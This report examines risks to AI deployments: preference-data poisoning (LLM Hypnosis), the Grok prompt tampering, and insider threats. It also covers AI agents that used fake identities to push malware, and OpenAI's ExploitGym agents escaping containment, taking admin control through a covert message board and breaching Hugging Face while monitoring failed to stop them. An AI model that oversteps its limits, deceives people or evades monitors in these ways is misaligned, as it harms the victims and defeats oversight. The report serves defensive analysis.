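OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), a safety report released with the model, describes a more direct approach. OpenAI scored the model's answers for sycophancy in conversations resembling real use, and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the latest version of GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040 (lower scores are better). In early live tests of the main model, sycophantic answers were 69% less common than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

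That is a large improvement, and the live figures suggest that it extends beyond the test set. But OpenAI made all these measurements itself and described the live ones as preliminary. The card also does not state whether the same method scored answers in both training and testing. If so, the model may have learned to give flawed answers that the method misses, and the scores would overstate how well the model behaves.

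OpenAI's more recent reports give sycophancy less prominence. *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August report on new default models for ChatGPT, has no separate section on sycophancy. The closest test is for emotional reliance and has a simulated user press the model over a long conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the new models, gave acceptable answers 96.1% of the time, compared with 98.9% for the model it replaced. OpenAI did not consider the difference statistically significant.

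The same report describes a release decision similar to the one in 2025. The share of acceptable answers in simulated conversations about self-harm fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, a statistically significant fall, but OpenAI's live tests found no increase in undesirable answers. OpenAI released the model and said it would keep monitoring it and investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. The simulations use deliberately difficult conversations, so these figures don't measure how often answers are acceptable in ordinary ones. However, live tests can easily miss rare harms, and OpenAI had again released a model despite a warning when the live results were more favourable.

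### Planting falsehoods through ratings

The people who rated GPT-4o presumably did so honestly. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues tested what a dishonest user could do. Their attacker has an ordinary account and can choose what to ask and how to rate the answer, but can't write the answer or access the training data. The attacker gets the model to give false or harmful answers some of the time, and rates those answers highly.

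Hillel and colleagues used KTO to tune Zephyr-7B, a small model that anyone can download, on 2,000 rated examples. The simulated attacker supplied 200 of these (10%), and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary preference data. They checked their results on a second small model, Qwen 2.5-7B.

They first measured how much ratings could change the model if the attacker had privileged access and could put chosen answers straight into the training data. The model then picked the planted falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and produced it in 93% of open-ended ones. These figures are an upper bound. An ordinary user can't do this, and had less success:

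| What the ordinary user planted | Share of multiple-choice questions with the planted answer | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| False facts about invented things | Rose from 5% to between 51% and 65%, depending on the attack | No lasting effect at this data size |
| False financial news | Rose from 34% to 80.7% | No lasting effect at this data size |
| An insecure way of writing code | Rose to 53% | 60% contained the insecure code |

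The multiple-choice questions had only two options, so a model that guessed would choose the planted answer half the time. A result of 51% or 53% means the attack removed the model's preference for the right answer without giving it a firm preference for the wrong one.

The open-ended result for code is more worrying, because programmers don't give the model two versions to choose from when they ask for code. In 60% of its solutions, the tuned model omitted a standard check on the identity of the website the code was contacting. Code without this check usually runs normally, so a programmer may not notice. Hillel and colleagues suggest that planting a new fact is harder because it has to override what the model has already learned, whereas the model had already learned to write the insecure code and only had to produce it more often. This fits the arithmetic above, in which the same reward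 increased a behaviour that occurred 30% of the time much more than one that occurred 1% of the time.

The attack barely affected the model's general ability. In the privileged test, its score on a short general-knowledge exam was 63.2% before tuning and 62.9% afterwards, so a developer who checked only that exam would have found nothing wrong.

These numbers may not hold for a commercial product. Hillel and colleagues simulated the whole process, and real companies may have safeguards that outsiders can't examine. Both models are also small, with about seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The tuning method also mattered more than the paper implies. With DPO, the model chose the planted answer in 11% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 5% of open-ended ones. Those rates are far below the 51% to 65% that Hillel and colleagues found with KTO on the same data,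 though they call the results comparable.

A share of 10% is also high for a service with millions of users. But the number of hostile examples seemed to matter more than their share. When Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 hostile examples with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news in 73% of multiple-choice questions. They suggest that the hostile ratings all push the model in one direction, while the ordinary ones concern other subjects and don't cancel them out. This result doesn't show whether 100 hostile ratings would still have an effect among ten million. Planted material appeared in only 16% of open-ended answers, even when 5,000 of 10,000 examples were hostile.

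In a small deployment, one resentful employee could quite plausibly supply 10% of the ratings. This would happen at the wholesaler if ten people rated the agent's answers equally often.

Attackers may also tamper with other people's ratings. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies an attacker who can only reverse preferences in an existing dataset. It notes that these reversals affect the finished model less directly and less predictably than tampering with numerical rewards. That makes the attacker's work harder, but it also means a developer can't judge the danger of a suspicious batch just by reading it.

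### Defences and their costs

Hillel and colleagues call for stronger defences and leave their design to later research. The measures below address different parts of the problem. Some would stop a hostile user but do nothing about honest users who reward flattery.

The simplest defence is to cap how much each account can contribute. If an attacker needs 200 hostile ratings and the developer counts at most five from each account, the attacker needs 40 accounts. Forty free accounts may be only a nuisance to create, but accounts that each require a paid subscription or a verified phone number cost more and leave more evidence. However, the figure of 200 comes from one experiment, and Hillel and colleagues found a statistically significant effect with 100 ratings, for which 20 accounts would be enough.

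Caps on feedback per account also discard honest work. A pharmacist who carefully reports 30 wrong answers about medicines would have no more influence than someone who clicked five times at random. Caps also would not have prevented the GPT-4o problem, because a bias shared by many users doesn't depend on any one account.

Filtering removes suspicious ratings before training. A developer might exclude conversations in which the user dictated the wording of the answer, or hold back a sudden burst of praise for one unusual claim until somebody has checked it. Attackers can avoid detection by varying their wording and spreading their ratings over several weeks. A filter that removes unusual opinions may also discard the rating of the only expert who noticed that a popular answer was wrong.

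*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes a filter that doesn't try to identify the attacker. In the simple models they analyse, reversing a preference changes the training by an amount that depends on how different the two answers are, and the developer can calculate it in advance. The developer can therefore find the pairs that would do the most harm if reversed, and either remove a chosen number of them or give them less weight. Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how far an attacker could then push the model from what clean data would have produced, provided that the developer has not underestimated the number of reversed preferences.

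Part of that limit comes from the defence itself, because removing pairs distorts the training even if nobody has attacked, and the pairs that could do the most harm may also be very informative. The proof covers models much simpler than ChatGPT, although Yang and colleagues also ran preliminary experiments with small models that the proof doesn't cover. The guarantee may not apply to the attack in *LLM Hypnosis*, because that attacker also chooses the questions, while theirs only reverses existing preferences.

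Developers don't need to rely on opinions when software can check the answer. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that when a training method called GRPO scores answers by a fixed rule, it uses no outside preferences, so an attacker has no ratings to corrupt. This holds if one trusted organisation runs the training. The wholesaler could use this approach for many of the agent's answers, such as whether an invoice is overdue, which software can check against its accounts. It would still need raters for matters such as whether an explanation is clear.

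Before releasing a retrained model, the developer should compare it with the previous version on the same prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a way to do this with past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data. The new and old models each write the last reply again, and OpenAI uses automatic labels to compare how often their replies are bad. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the method predicted that prohibited sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that unacceptable replies about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. When OpenAI checked the method against the actual results for an older model, the estimates were typically wrong by a factor of 1.2.

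In that report OpenAI applied the method to prohibited content, but a developer could label sycophantic replies or insecure code in the same way. The method's main drawback is how much data it needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.05% to 0.07% at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 235,000 conversations for each model. The wholesaler will never have that many, so it can detect only large changes, or changes on topics it decides to test closely. It could use the ratings to choose those topics. If 60 ratings in a month concern one supplier, the developer should ask both versions of the model about that supplier.

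Held-out factual tests, which use questions with known answers that the developer keeps out of training, are more practical for a small organisation. To test for sycophancy, the developer can ask each question twice, once neutrally and once with a mistaken opinion from the user, and count how often the opinion changes a correct answer. For example, the wholesaler could ask whether an invoice is overdue, then ask again after adding "I'm fairly sure we paid this". Somebody has to write the questions and replace outdated ones, and the tests cannot detect errors on subjects that nobody thought to include. If the developer later uses the sycophancy score as a reward, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, it needs a separate set of questions for the final test.

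Staged release limits how many people a bad update can reach. A developer might give it to 1% of users for two weeks, then to 10%. The first 1% are still exposed to the risk, and if the update also fixes errors, everyone else waits longer for the fixes. Staging is also useless if the developer measures the wrong thing at each stage. OpenAI tried the GPT-4o update on a small group first and continued because those users approved of it. The wholesaler should check a sample of answers against its accounts at each stage and decide beforehand what error rate will make it stop the release.

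If a fault gets through anyway, the developer needs to be able to return to the previous version. OpenAI's rollback took a day even with a large engineering staff, so the process is worth practising. OpenAI changed the system prompt faster, but later noted that such changes affect a model's answers less than further training does. Restoring the old model also leaves the bad ratings in storage, and the next round of training may bring the fault back unless the developer can trace and remove them. The developer therefore has to record which account gave each rating and which version of the model it was used to train. That record is personal data and needs protection.

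Rollback works only after someone has noticed the fault. GPT-4o's flattery was obvious within days, whereas a planted coding habit might go unnoticed for months.

### Using feedback to find faults

User feedback misled OpenAI before the launch but helped expose the mistake afterwards. In the two days after the rollout, OpenAI monitored early use and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Meanwhile, users had published replies from the model that no release test had produced. They were using the model in ways OpenAI had not fully anticipated, and the company acknowledged paying too little attention to how many people sought deeply personal advice.

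A complaint with the conversation attached is much more useful than a thumbs-down, because someone can read it and judge whether the user is right. One of the tests in OpenAI's August 2026 report is built from conversations, with identifying details removed, that users had flagged as containing factual errors. GPT-5.6 Sol made about 60% fewer factual errors on this test than the model it was compared with, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna about 30% fewer. An AI model with web access graded the answers, so users' complaints determined which conversations went into the test but not which answers counted as correct.

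This arrangement is safer than training directly on ratings because a false complaint doesn't reward the model for a false answer. The complaint may still waste an investigator's time or put a pointless question in the test. An attacker could also send thousands of complaints to bury a real one, so the developer should group similar reports and limit how many one account can submit.

The wholesaler could put a "this is wrong" button beside each of the agent's answers. If the agent tells a clerk that an invoice is not yet due and the clerk presses the button, the report should go to a colleague who can look up the date. If the clerk is right, that colleague corrects the record of the answer, adds the question to the held-out test, and checks whether the agent has given anyone else the same answer.

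## Protecting the people who hold privileged access

An attacker with the wholesaler's administrator login could remove the rule that sends changes of bank details to a clerk. This could do as much harm in one evening as an attack through ratings, which requires many ratings and takes effect only after the developer retrains the model.

No software would block an administrator from changing a rule they have the right to change. A permission system can establish which account made a change and whether that account may make it, but not whether the account's owner was at the keyboard or had been bribed.

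The manager, the clerks and the maintainers of open-source software are all targets for the same reason. Maintainers decide which changes enter a program whose code anyone may read and reuse, and a change they accept can affect every company that installs the next version.

### How attackers get access, and what it costs to stop them

Impersonation is often the easiest way to exploit someone with privileged access. A fraudster rings the manager, claims to be a director, and asks for one supplier's invoices to skip the usual checks. The manager can hang up and ring the director on the number the company already has. This takes two minutes, or a day if the director is on a long flight, so it works only if directors accept the delay.

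A thief can use a stolen credential without talking to anyone. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, described the theft of an API key, a secret code that lets one program use another company's service. METR and an outside consultant found no sign that the thief had got anything else. METR then clarified its rules about keeping credentials on devices it doesn't own, began reviewing the security of applications its researchers put online, and added spending alerts to its keys where it could. These alerts can reveal a thief who runs up a bill, but they would miss one who logs in as the administrator to change a single line.

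Short-lived access makes a stolen credential less useful to a thief. If the administrator's special rights expire after an hour, a thief who finds the access key a week later can do nothing with it. But the administrator has to request access several times a day, and the service that grants it may fail when somebody needs to stop the agent. The wholesaler would therefore need an emergency login, stored offline, that alerts several people whenever anyone uses it.

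A bribed employee passes all these checks, because the right person is using the right login. Separating duties, so that nobody can complete a task alone, makes a bribe less useful. At the wholesaler, for example, the person who writes the agent's instructions would be unable to install them. A two-person change applies the same principle to a single step, with the software holding a new instruction until a second named person approves it. A briber then has to corrupt two people, and either may report the offer.

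If the wholesaler makes 30 changes a month to instructions, permissions and tools, and the second person spends ten minutes on each, the work takes five hours a month, which most firms can spare. In a firm with one administrator, it is harder to find a second person who understands the changes well enough to refuse a bad one.

An attack on XZ Utils, a file-compression tool common on Linux computers, shows what can happen without a second approval. *Beneath the Mask* (Nealon, 2025) reports that a GitHub user called JiaT75 spent two years winning the maintainers' trust with many legitimate contributions. In February 2024 the user merged their own version of the software, which contained a backdoor aimed at the program that handles remote logins. A compulsory second approval would have made another person look at the code, but the backdoor was sophisticated and well disguised, so that person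 might have approved it too.

Unlike someone who takes a bribe, a victim of coercion may badly want to refuse. An employee who can't make a change alone has an honest excuse to give a blackmailer. Employees also need a confidential way to report pressure, and Ditz and colleagues recommend a secure channel for whistleblowers and a set procedure for escalating threats. The channel should bypass the employee's manager, who may be the one applying the pressure. Whoever receives the reports must be senior enough to suspend someone's access at once, without treating that person as a suspect. They will spend some of their time on reports that are false or too vague to investigate. Ditz and colleagues give no evidence on how well such measures work.

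Disaffected employees can do harm without an outside attacker. An administrator who has just lost a promotion could raise the agent's payment limit and delete the record of the change. The wholesaler can prevent the deletion by sending each log entry immediately to a separate system where the administrator has no rights. This doesn't stop the change, and it helps only if somebody reads the log. The log also shows how employees spend their day, so the wholesaler should decide in advance who may look at it and why. Ending people's access on the day they leave takes less work, but someone else has to do it when the administrator leaves.

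### The unauthorised change to Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies to users on his social network, X. In the early hours of 14 May 2025, it began telling people about a "white genocide" in South Africa. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that it did this even when their questions were unrelated. X users reported the replies. Grok appeared to be working normally the next day.

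xAI's statement, quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, traced the replies to an unauthorised change at about 3:15 am Pacific time. Someone had edited the system prompt of the Grok bot on X so that it would give a specific response on a political topic. xAI acknowledged that this person had circumvented its review process for prompt changes.

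*xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that the person was an employee and that xAI disclosed neither the employee's identity nor how the change was made. Engadget notes that xAI also didn't say what had happened to the personnel involved. Without knowing how the change was made, it isn't clear whether the employee ignored a review that was only a company rule or got around one that software enforced. xAI needed to enforce the review in the first case and find out who had the rights to bypass it in the second.

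Before the May incident, xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for one in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The article also reports that Grok questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust's death toll, and that xAI had not clarified whether the change of 14 May was responsible. A complete log of prompt changes, with a copy of each version, would help a company answer that question quickly.

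xAI reversed the change and promised additional checks to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. It also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, where the public could examine and comment on every change.

Publishing the prompt gives outsiders a log of changes, but only those that xAI publishes. An employee who can bypass the review may also be able to avoid publishing the change, and the public would then have to detect it from the chatbot's behaviour, as X users did in May. Attackers can also read a published prompt to learn which instructions they have to overcome. The wholesaler should keep its own agent's prompt private, because a fraudster could use it to learn which invoices the agent flags.

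The accounts of what xAI promised in May 2025 can't show whether the new checks worked. Outsiders can see unauthorised changes that reach the public, but not those that the checks block. xAI could provide better evidence by asking someone with an ordinary employee's access to try to change the prompt on their own, and then publishing the result.

A strict two-person rule for prompts would also make it harder to respond to emergencies. When OpenAI found that GPT-4o was flattering its users, it changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night. Under such a rule, it would have needed a second person on call. A company could let one person restore an earlier approved prompt at any hour, while still requiring two people for new wording. A dishonest employee acting alone could then do little more than restore an old version. This exception would not have covered OpenAI's fix, which was a new instruction.

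### The open-source maintainer who refused

In July 2026, people stopped an AI agent's attack that no technical barrier had blocked. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI models could solve a cybersecurity challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), one agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

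AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real people or organisations, spread across 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

These shares don't measure how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the runs weren't independent. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the set-up led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the intended limits. AISI does not know for certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

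AISI credits the maintainer with catching the code, but Reuters (2026) found that a computer science student in Texas had raised the alarm. Sinan Can Demir, who was looking for projects to contribute to, warned on the project's page that the proposed change contained malware. The agent denied it, then used a second invented person to support the denial and press the maintainer to accept the change. Demir told Reuters that their arguments made him wonder whether he was wrongly accusing someone. He checked his suspicions with Anthropic's chatbot Claude and stood by his warning. The maintainer then rejected the change "for security reasons".

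Several things made the refusal possible. The code was public, so a stranger could inspect it and Demir could check the agent's claims against it. The maintainer could read his warning before deciding. The agent also had to persuade the maintainer because it could not merge the change itself, whereas the attacker at XZ Utils had gained the power to merge changes.

Demir's use of Claude is harder to recommend as a general method. It gave him a second opinion from outside the argument, but a sycophantic chatbot might also have agreed with a false accusation. Running suspicious code in an isolated environment gives better evidence, and AISI says a member of the public did this with the agent's code.

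AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Demir found the code because he had been turned down for more than 20 internships and wanted to improve his portfolio. The wholesaler can't count on someone like him to examine every outside tool it uses. It could hold each update for a week and run it in an isolated copy of the system, although this would also delay urgent security fixes.

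The fake identities also expose a weakness in two-person changes. If the software counts accounts, one attacker with two accounts can supply both approvals. The organisation has to tie each approval to a person whose identity it has already checked. This is difficult for open-source projects, where many contributors have never met.

### Whether training staff helps

Organisations commonly respond to all these threats by training staff to recognise them. Ditz and colleagues recommend exercises such as simulated phishing, in which an organisation sends its own employees emails that imitate a fraudster's. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested such exercises at UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare organisation in California.

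The experiment ran simulated attacks on 19,789 employees for eight months in 2023. Each employee received one fake email a month, and the researchers used ten different emails. They randomly assigned employees to five groups. In four of the groups, anyone who clicked the link saw a training page, which was either general or about that particular email, and either static or interactive. In the fifth, the control group, they saw only an error message.

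Averaged over the ten emails, about 14% of the control group and 12% of the trained groups clicked. The exact difference was 1.7 percentage points. It was statistically significant, but the choice of email mattered far more, as these six examples show:

| Subject of the fake email | Control group who clicked | Trained groups who clicked (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.9% |
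| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Enrolment in staff benefits | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Traffic violation | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

By the eighth month, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. An attacker may need only one click. If 20 people each have a 14% chance of clicking and decide independently, the chance that at least one of them clicks is 95%. Cutting each person's chance to 12% lowers the group's chance only to 92%.

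The organisation's compulsory annual security course seemed to make no difference either. Employees who had taken it within the previous month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year earlier. This comparison was not randomised, but Ho and colleagues adjusted for the email, the month and each person's earlier failures.

The training pages probably had a small effect partly because few people read them. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Employees who completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who were offered one but didn't finish it. Careful people may be more likely to finish, but people who finished a static page showed no such benefit, so the interactive sessions may have taught employees something.

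Other studies of training have had conflicting results. Ho and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which training clearly helped, though the volunteers often spent several minutes on the material. They also cite a study of a company with 19,000 employees that found a benefit but did not assign employees at random. In a 15-month randomised trial with 14,000 employees, trained staff did worse than untrained staff. A smaller follow-up found a slight improvement, but emails that only warned of the consequences of failing worked just as well.

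The San Diego study measured clicks, so it doesn't show how many people would have entered a password or how many would have reported the email. Both matter to the wholesaler, since one early report would let the administrator delete the message from everyone else's inbox. Training may still be worth a few minutes if it teaches people where to report.

But it should not be the main protection for a login that can change the agent. For that, the wholesaler can give the administrator and the manager hardware security keys, small devices that work only with the genuine login page. An employee who falls for a fake page then has no reusable password to give away. An attacker may pose as an employee who has lost a key, so the wholesaler should replace keys only in person.

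### When the persuader is an AI

Attackers can now also use AI to do the persuading. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published in June 2026), AI systems shifted political attitudes 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did. In a separate experiment, an AI's effect on donations to a charity was more than three times that of professional canvassers.

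The AI's advantage over the debaters disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, which suggests that the advantage came from the amount of information the AI could supply. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

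The participants were volunteers in online studies and had no security rules to follow, so an administrator who knows the company's procedures may be harder to persuade. Most of the effect on attitudes had also faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, but this offers little protection because an approval takes effect immediately.

An organisation can rely less on people resisting persuasion by limiting what a persuader can say to them. Anthropic does something similar when it withholds the agent's explanations from Claude Code's automatic check. The wholesaler's approval screen could show the old account number, the new one and the original email, but leave out the agent's argument for the change. A compulsory call to the supplier would add protection even if the email is convincing.

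## Turning warnings into decisions to halt

Suppose a clerk at the wholesaler makes the compulsory call, and the supplier replies that it has not changed banks. The clerk refuses the change, but the fraudster may have written in the names of other suppliers too. Only the administrator can stop the agent, so the warning has to reach the administrator, who then has to act on it.

The path from warning to halt has six steps, and any of them can fail.

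| Step | At the wholesaler | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The clerk learns that the email is a forgery | Nobody makes the call |
| Delivery | The clerk tells the administrator | The message waits in the inbox of someone on holiday |
| Interpretation | The administrator finds that the agent has read eleven more emails from the same sender | The administrator assumes it was a single bad email |
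| Decision | The administrator chooses to stop the agent | The manager objects because it is the end of the month |
| Halt | The administrator disables the agent's account | The agent keeps working through a second account |
| Confirmation | A colleague checks that the payment system is receiving nothing new from the agent | Everyone assumes the command worked |

If each step works 95% of the time and the failures are independent, the whole path works less than three-quarters of the time.

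### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

On 11 July 2026, OpenAI's agents began breaking into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This happened during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

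OpenAI had three warnings before the breach. The first came in late May, when an internal team saw instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board. Agents had created the board by leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, a shared store of software packages.

The second was an alert on 27 June from a security monitoring tool that had detected something scanning OpenAI's internal research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

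The third came on 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had knocked Artifactory offline. This time responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders shut it down, rebuilt it, blocked the flaw the agents had used and reported it to the software's developer. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

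OpenAI lists no alerts during the agents' three days inside Hugging Face. The next alert it lists came on 19 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

The alert on 19 July concerned the agents' activity on OpenAI's own network. While investigating it, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. It also told OpenAI that it had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its own investigation. OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers only because it had contacted Hugging Face about the credentials, a discovery that Willison (2026) calls his favourite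 detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| A team sees forbidden internet access, about 26 May | Breach begins, 11 July | About 46 days |
| Alert, 27 June | Breach begins, 11 July | 14 days |
| Alert, 27 June | OpenAI links its agents to the breach, 20 July | 23 days |
| Breach begins, 11 July | OpenAI links its agents to the breach, 20 July | 9 days |
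| Hugging Face's announcement, 16 July | OpenAI links its agents to the breach, 20 July | 4 days |

Several of Hugging Face's security tools gave signals during the attack, but nobody connected them or raised their priority in time, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT firm noze. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that linking the signals eventually exposed the breach. The last agent action that Hugging Face recovered came about 58 hours after its servers first leaked a secret. By then, its security team had cut the agents' network access.

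### Who knew, and what OpenAI has not explained

Different people at OpenAI knew about different parts of what had happened. The team in May knew about the message board and the internet access. The on-call staff who responded on 27 June knew about the message board and the scan. Yet OpenAI says that on 5 July, eight days later, the board's existence was still "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents.

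This probably affected the response. Leaders knew only about a compromised server, and they repaired it quickly. If they had also seen the May and June findings, they would have known that agents were repeatedly looking for ways out and sharing what they found, which repairing one server would not have stopped.

OpenAI doesn't identify the team that made the discovery in May or say whether the team told anyone. It also doesn't explain why the on-call staff thought the June run could continue, whom they advised, or who approved the restart on 7 July. On 26 May agents had also used exposed user credentials to write to Hugging Face's site. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this was connected to the July breach, but it doesn't say whether anybody noticed at the time.

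Outsiders can't fill in these gaps. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI research organisation, for an independent analysis, but limited it to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. All three warnings came before that period, so the public has only OpenAI's account of them. Forlini also notes that OpenAI has not published the prompt it gave the agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, has asked the company for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

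### Was it only clear in hindsight?

In the technical report, OpenAI writes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post from the same day, it writes "should have" instead. It also admits there that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident.

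The hindsight defence is strongest for 27 June. A hacking test naturally sets off alerts about hacking, so a responder who finds an agent scanning a network during the test may reasonably think the agent is doing its job. Judging the decision fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts the responders had rightly dismissed, which OpenAI does not report.

This defence is weaker for late May. OODA Loop's *What Happened*, a critical account, points out that the agents first built their message board during training, when there was no hacking test to excuse it. OpenAI had also already forbidden the internet access, so recognising that an agent had broken the rule did not require hindsight.

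The defence hardly works for 5 July. By then responders knew that agents had taken control of a shared service, and the tests were running again two days later. They couldn't have predicted an attack on Hugging Face in particular, but they had enough reason to keep the tests stopped, because they knew that the agents had defeated one restriction and that nobody had yet explained why they were trying to.

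One team at OpenAI knew in late May that the company's models were reaching the internet, but the leaders who most needed the information apparently didn't have it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* is therefore right only about that team when it states that OpenAI "knew in late May". Forlini's conclusion that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate is correct for the breach itself. In May and June, however, people did notice the agents' behaviour, and better monitoring would not have made anyone act on it.

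### What an agent can do in half an hour

According to the timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, dating from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. That is an average of 163 actions an hour for about four and a half days.

The agents' pace varied a lot. By noze's daily totals, they took 1,135 actions on 10 July, an average of about 24 every half hour, and 7,677 on 11 July, an average of about 160.

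These figures are a rough guide to danger. Most of the actions failed, as Hugging Face told Fortune (2026), and some of the early ones prepared the attack on another company's servers. But the total includes only the actions Hugging Face could recover.

OpenAI's table of events gives a better idea of how much can go wrong in half an hour. At 04:35 UTC on 11 July, an agent uploaded a malicious dataset to Hugging Face. Three minutes later, one of Hugging Face's servers processed it and exposed internal settings. By 05:04, 29 minutes after the upload, the agents' message board held working credentials for Hugging Face's production systems, where hundreds of other agents could find them.

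The agents were also fairly careful. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune that whenever an agent sent a destructive command to the company's cloud provider, the agent used a setting that only simulates the command. A criminal with similar agents would have no reason to take that precaution.

### OpenAI's 30-minute targets

OpenAI now has AI monitors that read its models' written reasoning and actions. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and if the people paged cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

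Together the two limits allow an hour from flag to pause, not counting the time a monitor needs to notice the problem. The agents that attacked Hugging Face averaged 163 actions an hour, and about 320 an hour on their busiest day.

On 19 July, responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert at 12:03. At 14:43, agents stole credentials and used them to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. They took over the machine that ran Artifactory at 15:59 and gave themselves a new administrator account at 16:48. Even a pause an hour after the alert would have prevented all of this.

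A pause at 05:35 on 11 July would have come too late to stop the first theft, which took three minutes. It would still have prevented most of the damage, because the agents did not run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers until 16:07 that day. Half-hour limits can stop an intrusion from spreading, but technical limits have to prevent the first loss.

The more important change is that a run can continue after an alert only if someone establishes that the alert is false. On 27 June the run continued because nobody had established that it was dangerous. The alert was accurate, since agents were scanning the network, so the new rule would have required responders to pause the run even if they thought the scan was harmless.

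That depends on someone classing the alert as severe. OpenAI was still developing its severity levels when it published the report in August. If it ranks a network scan during a hacking test as routine, the June decision could happen again.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to make the monitors better at recognising that kind of behaviour. They may do worse on new kinds of behaviour. OpenAI doesn't give a false alarm rate either, and people who get too many pages will start to dismiss them.

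The 30-minute rule also depends on someone answering the page. In August OpenAI was working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responded, and it described fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems as its end goal.

OpenAI soon faced a similar decision. On 20 September 2026, an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses and put questions to an outside chatbot, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped that run and, within days, announced a much wider pause. Staff had also seen forbidden internet access in May, but OpenAI's report mentions no halt in response.

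So OpenAI treated a similar sign much more seriously in September, but that doesn't show that its new alert system was fast. To judge its speed, an outsider would need to know when the agent got out, when a person first knew and when the run stopped. The escape also means that OpenAI's tighter network controls had left at least one route to the internet open.

### Halting first and investigating afterwards

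If an agent takes 82 actions every half hour, it will have taken 82 more by the time a responder who needs 30 minutes has understood an alert. Software can halt the agent in seconds, but it is less good at deciding whether to restart it, which requires someone to find out what happened and whether it could happen again. It is therefore sensible to have software halt the agent and people decide whether to restart it.

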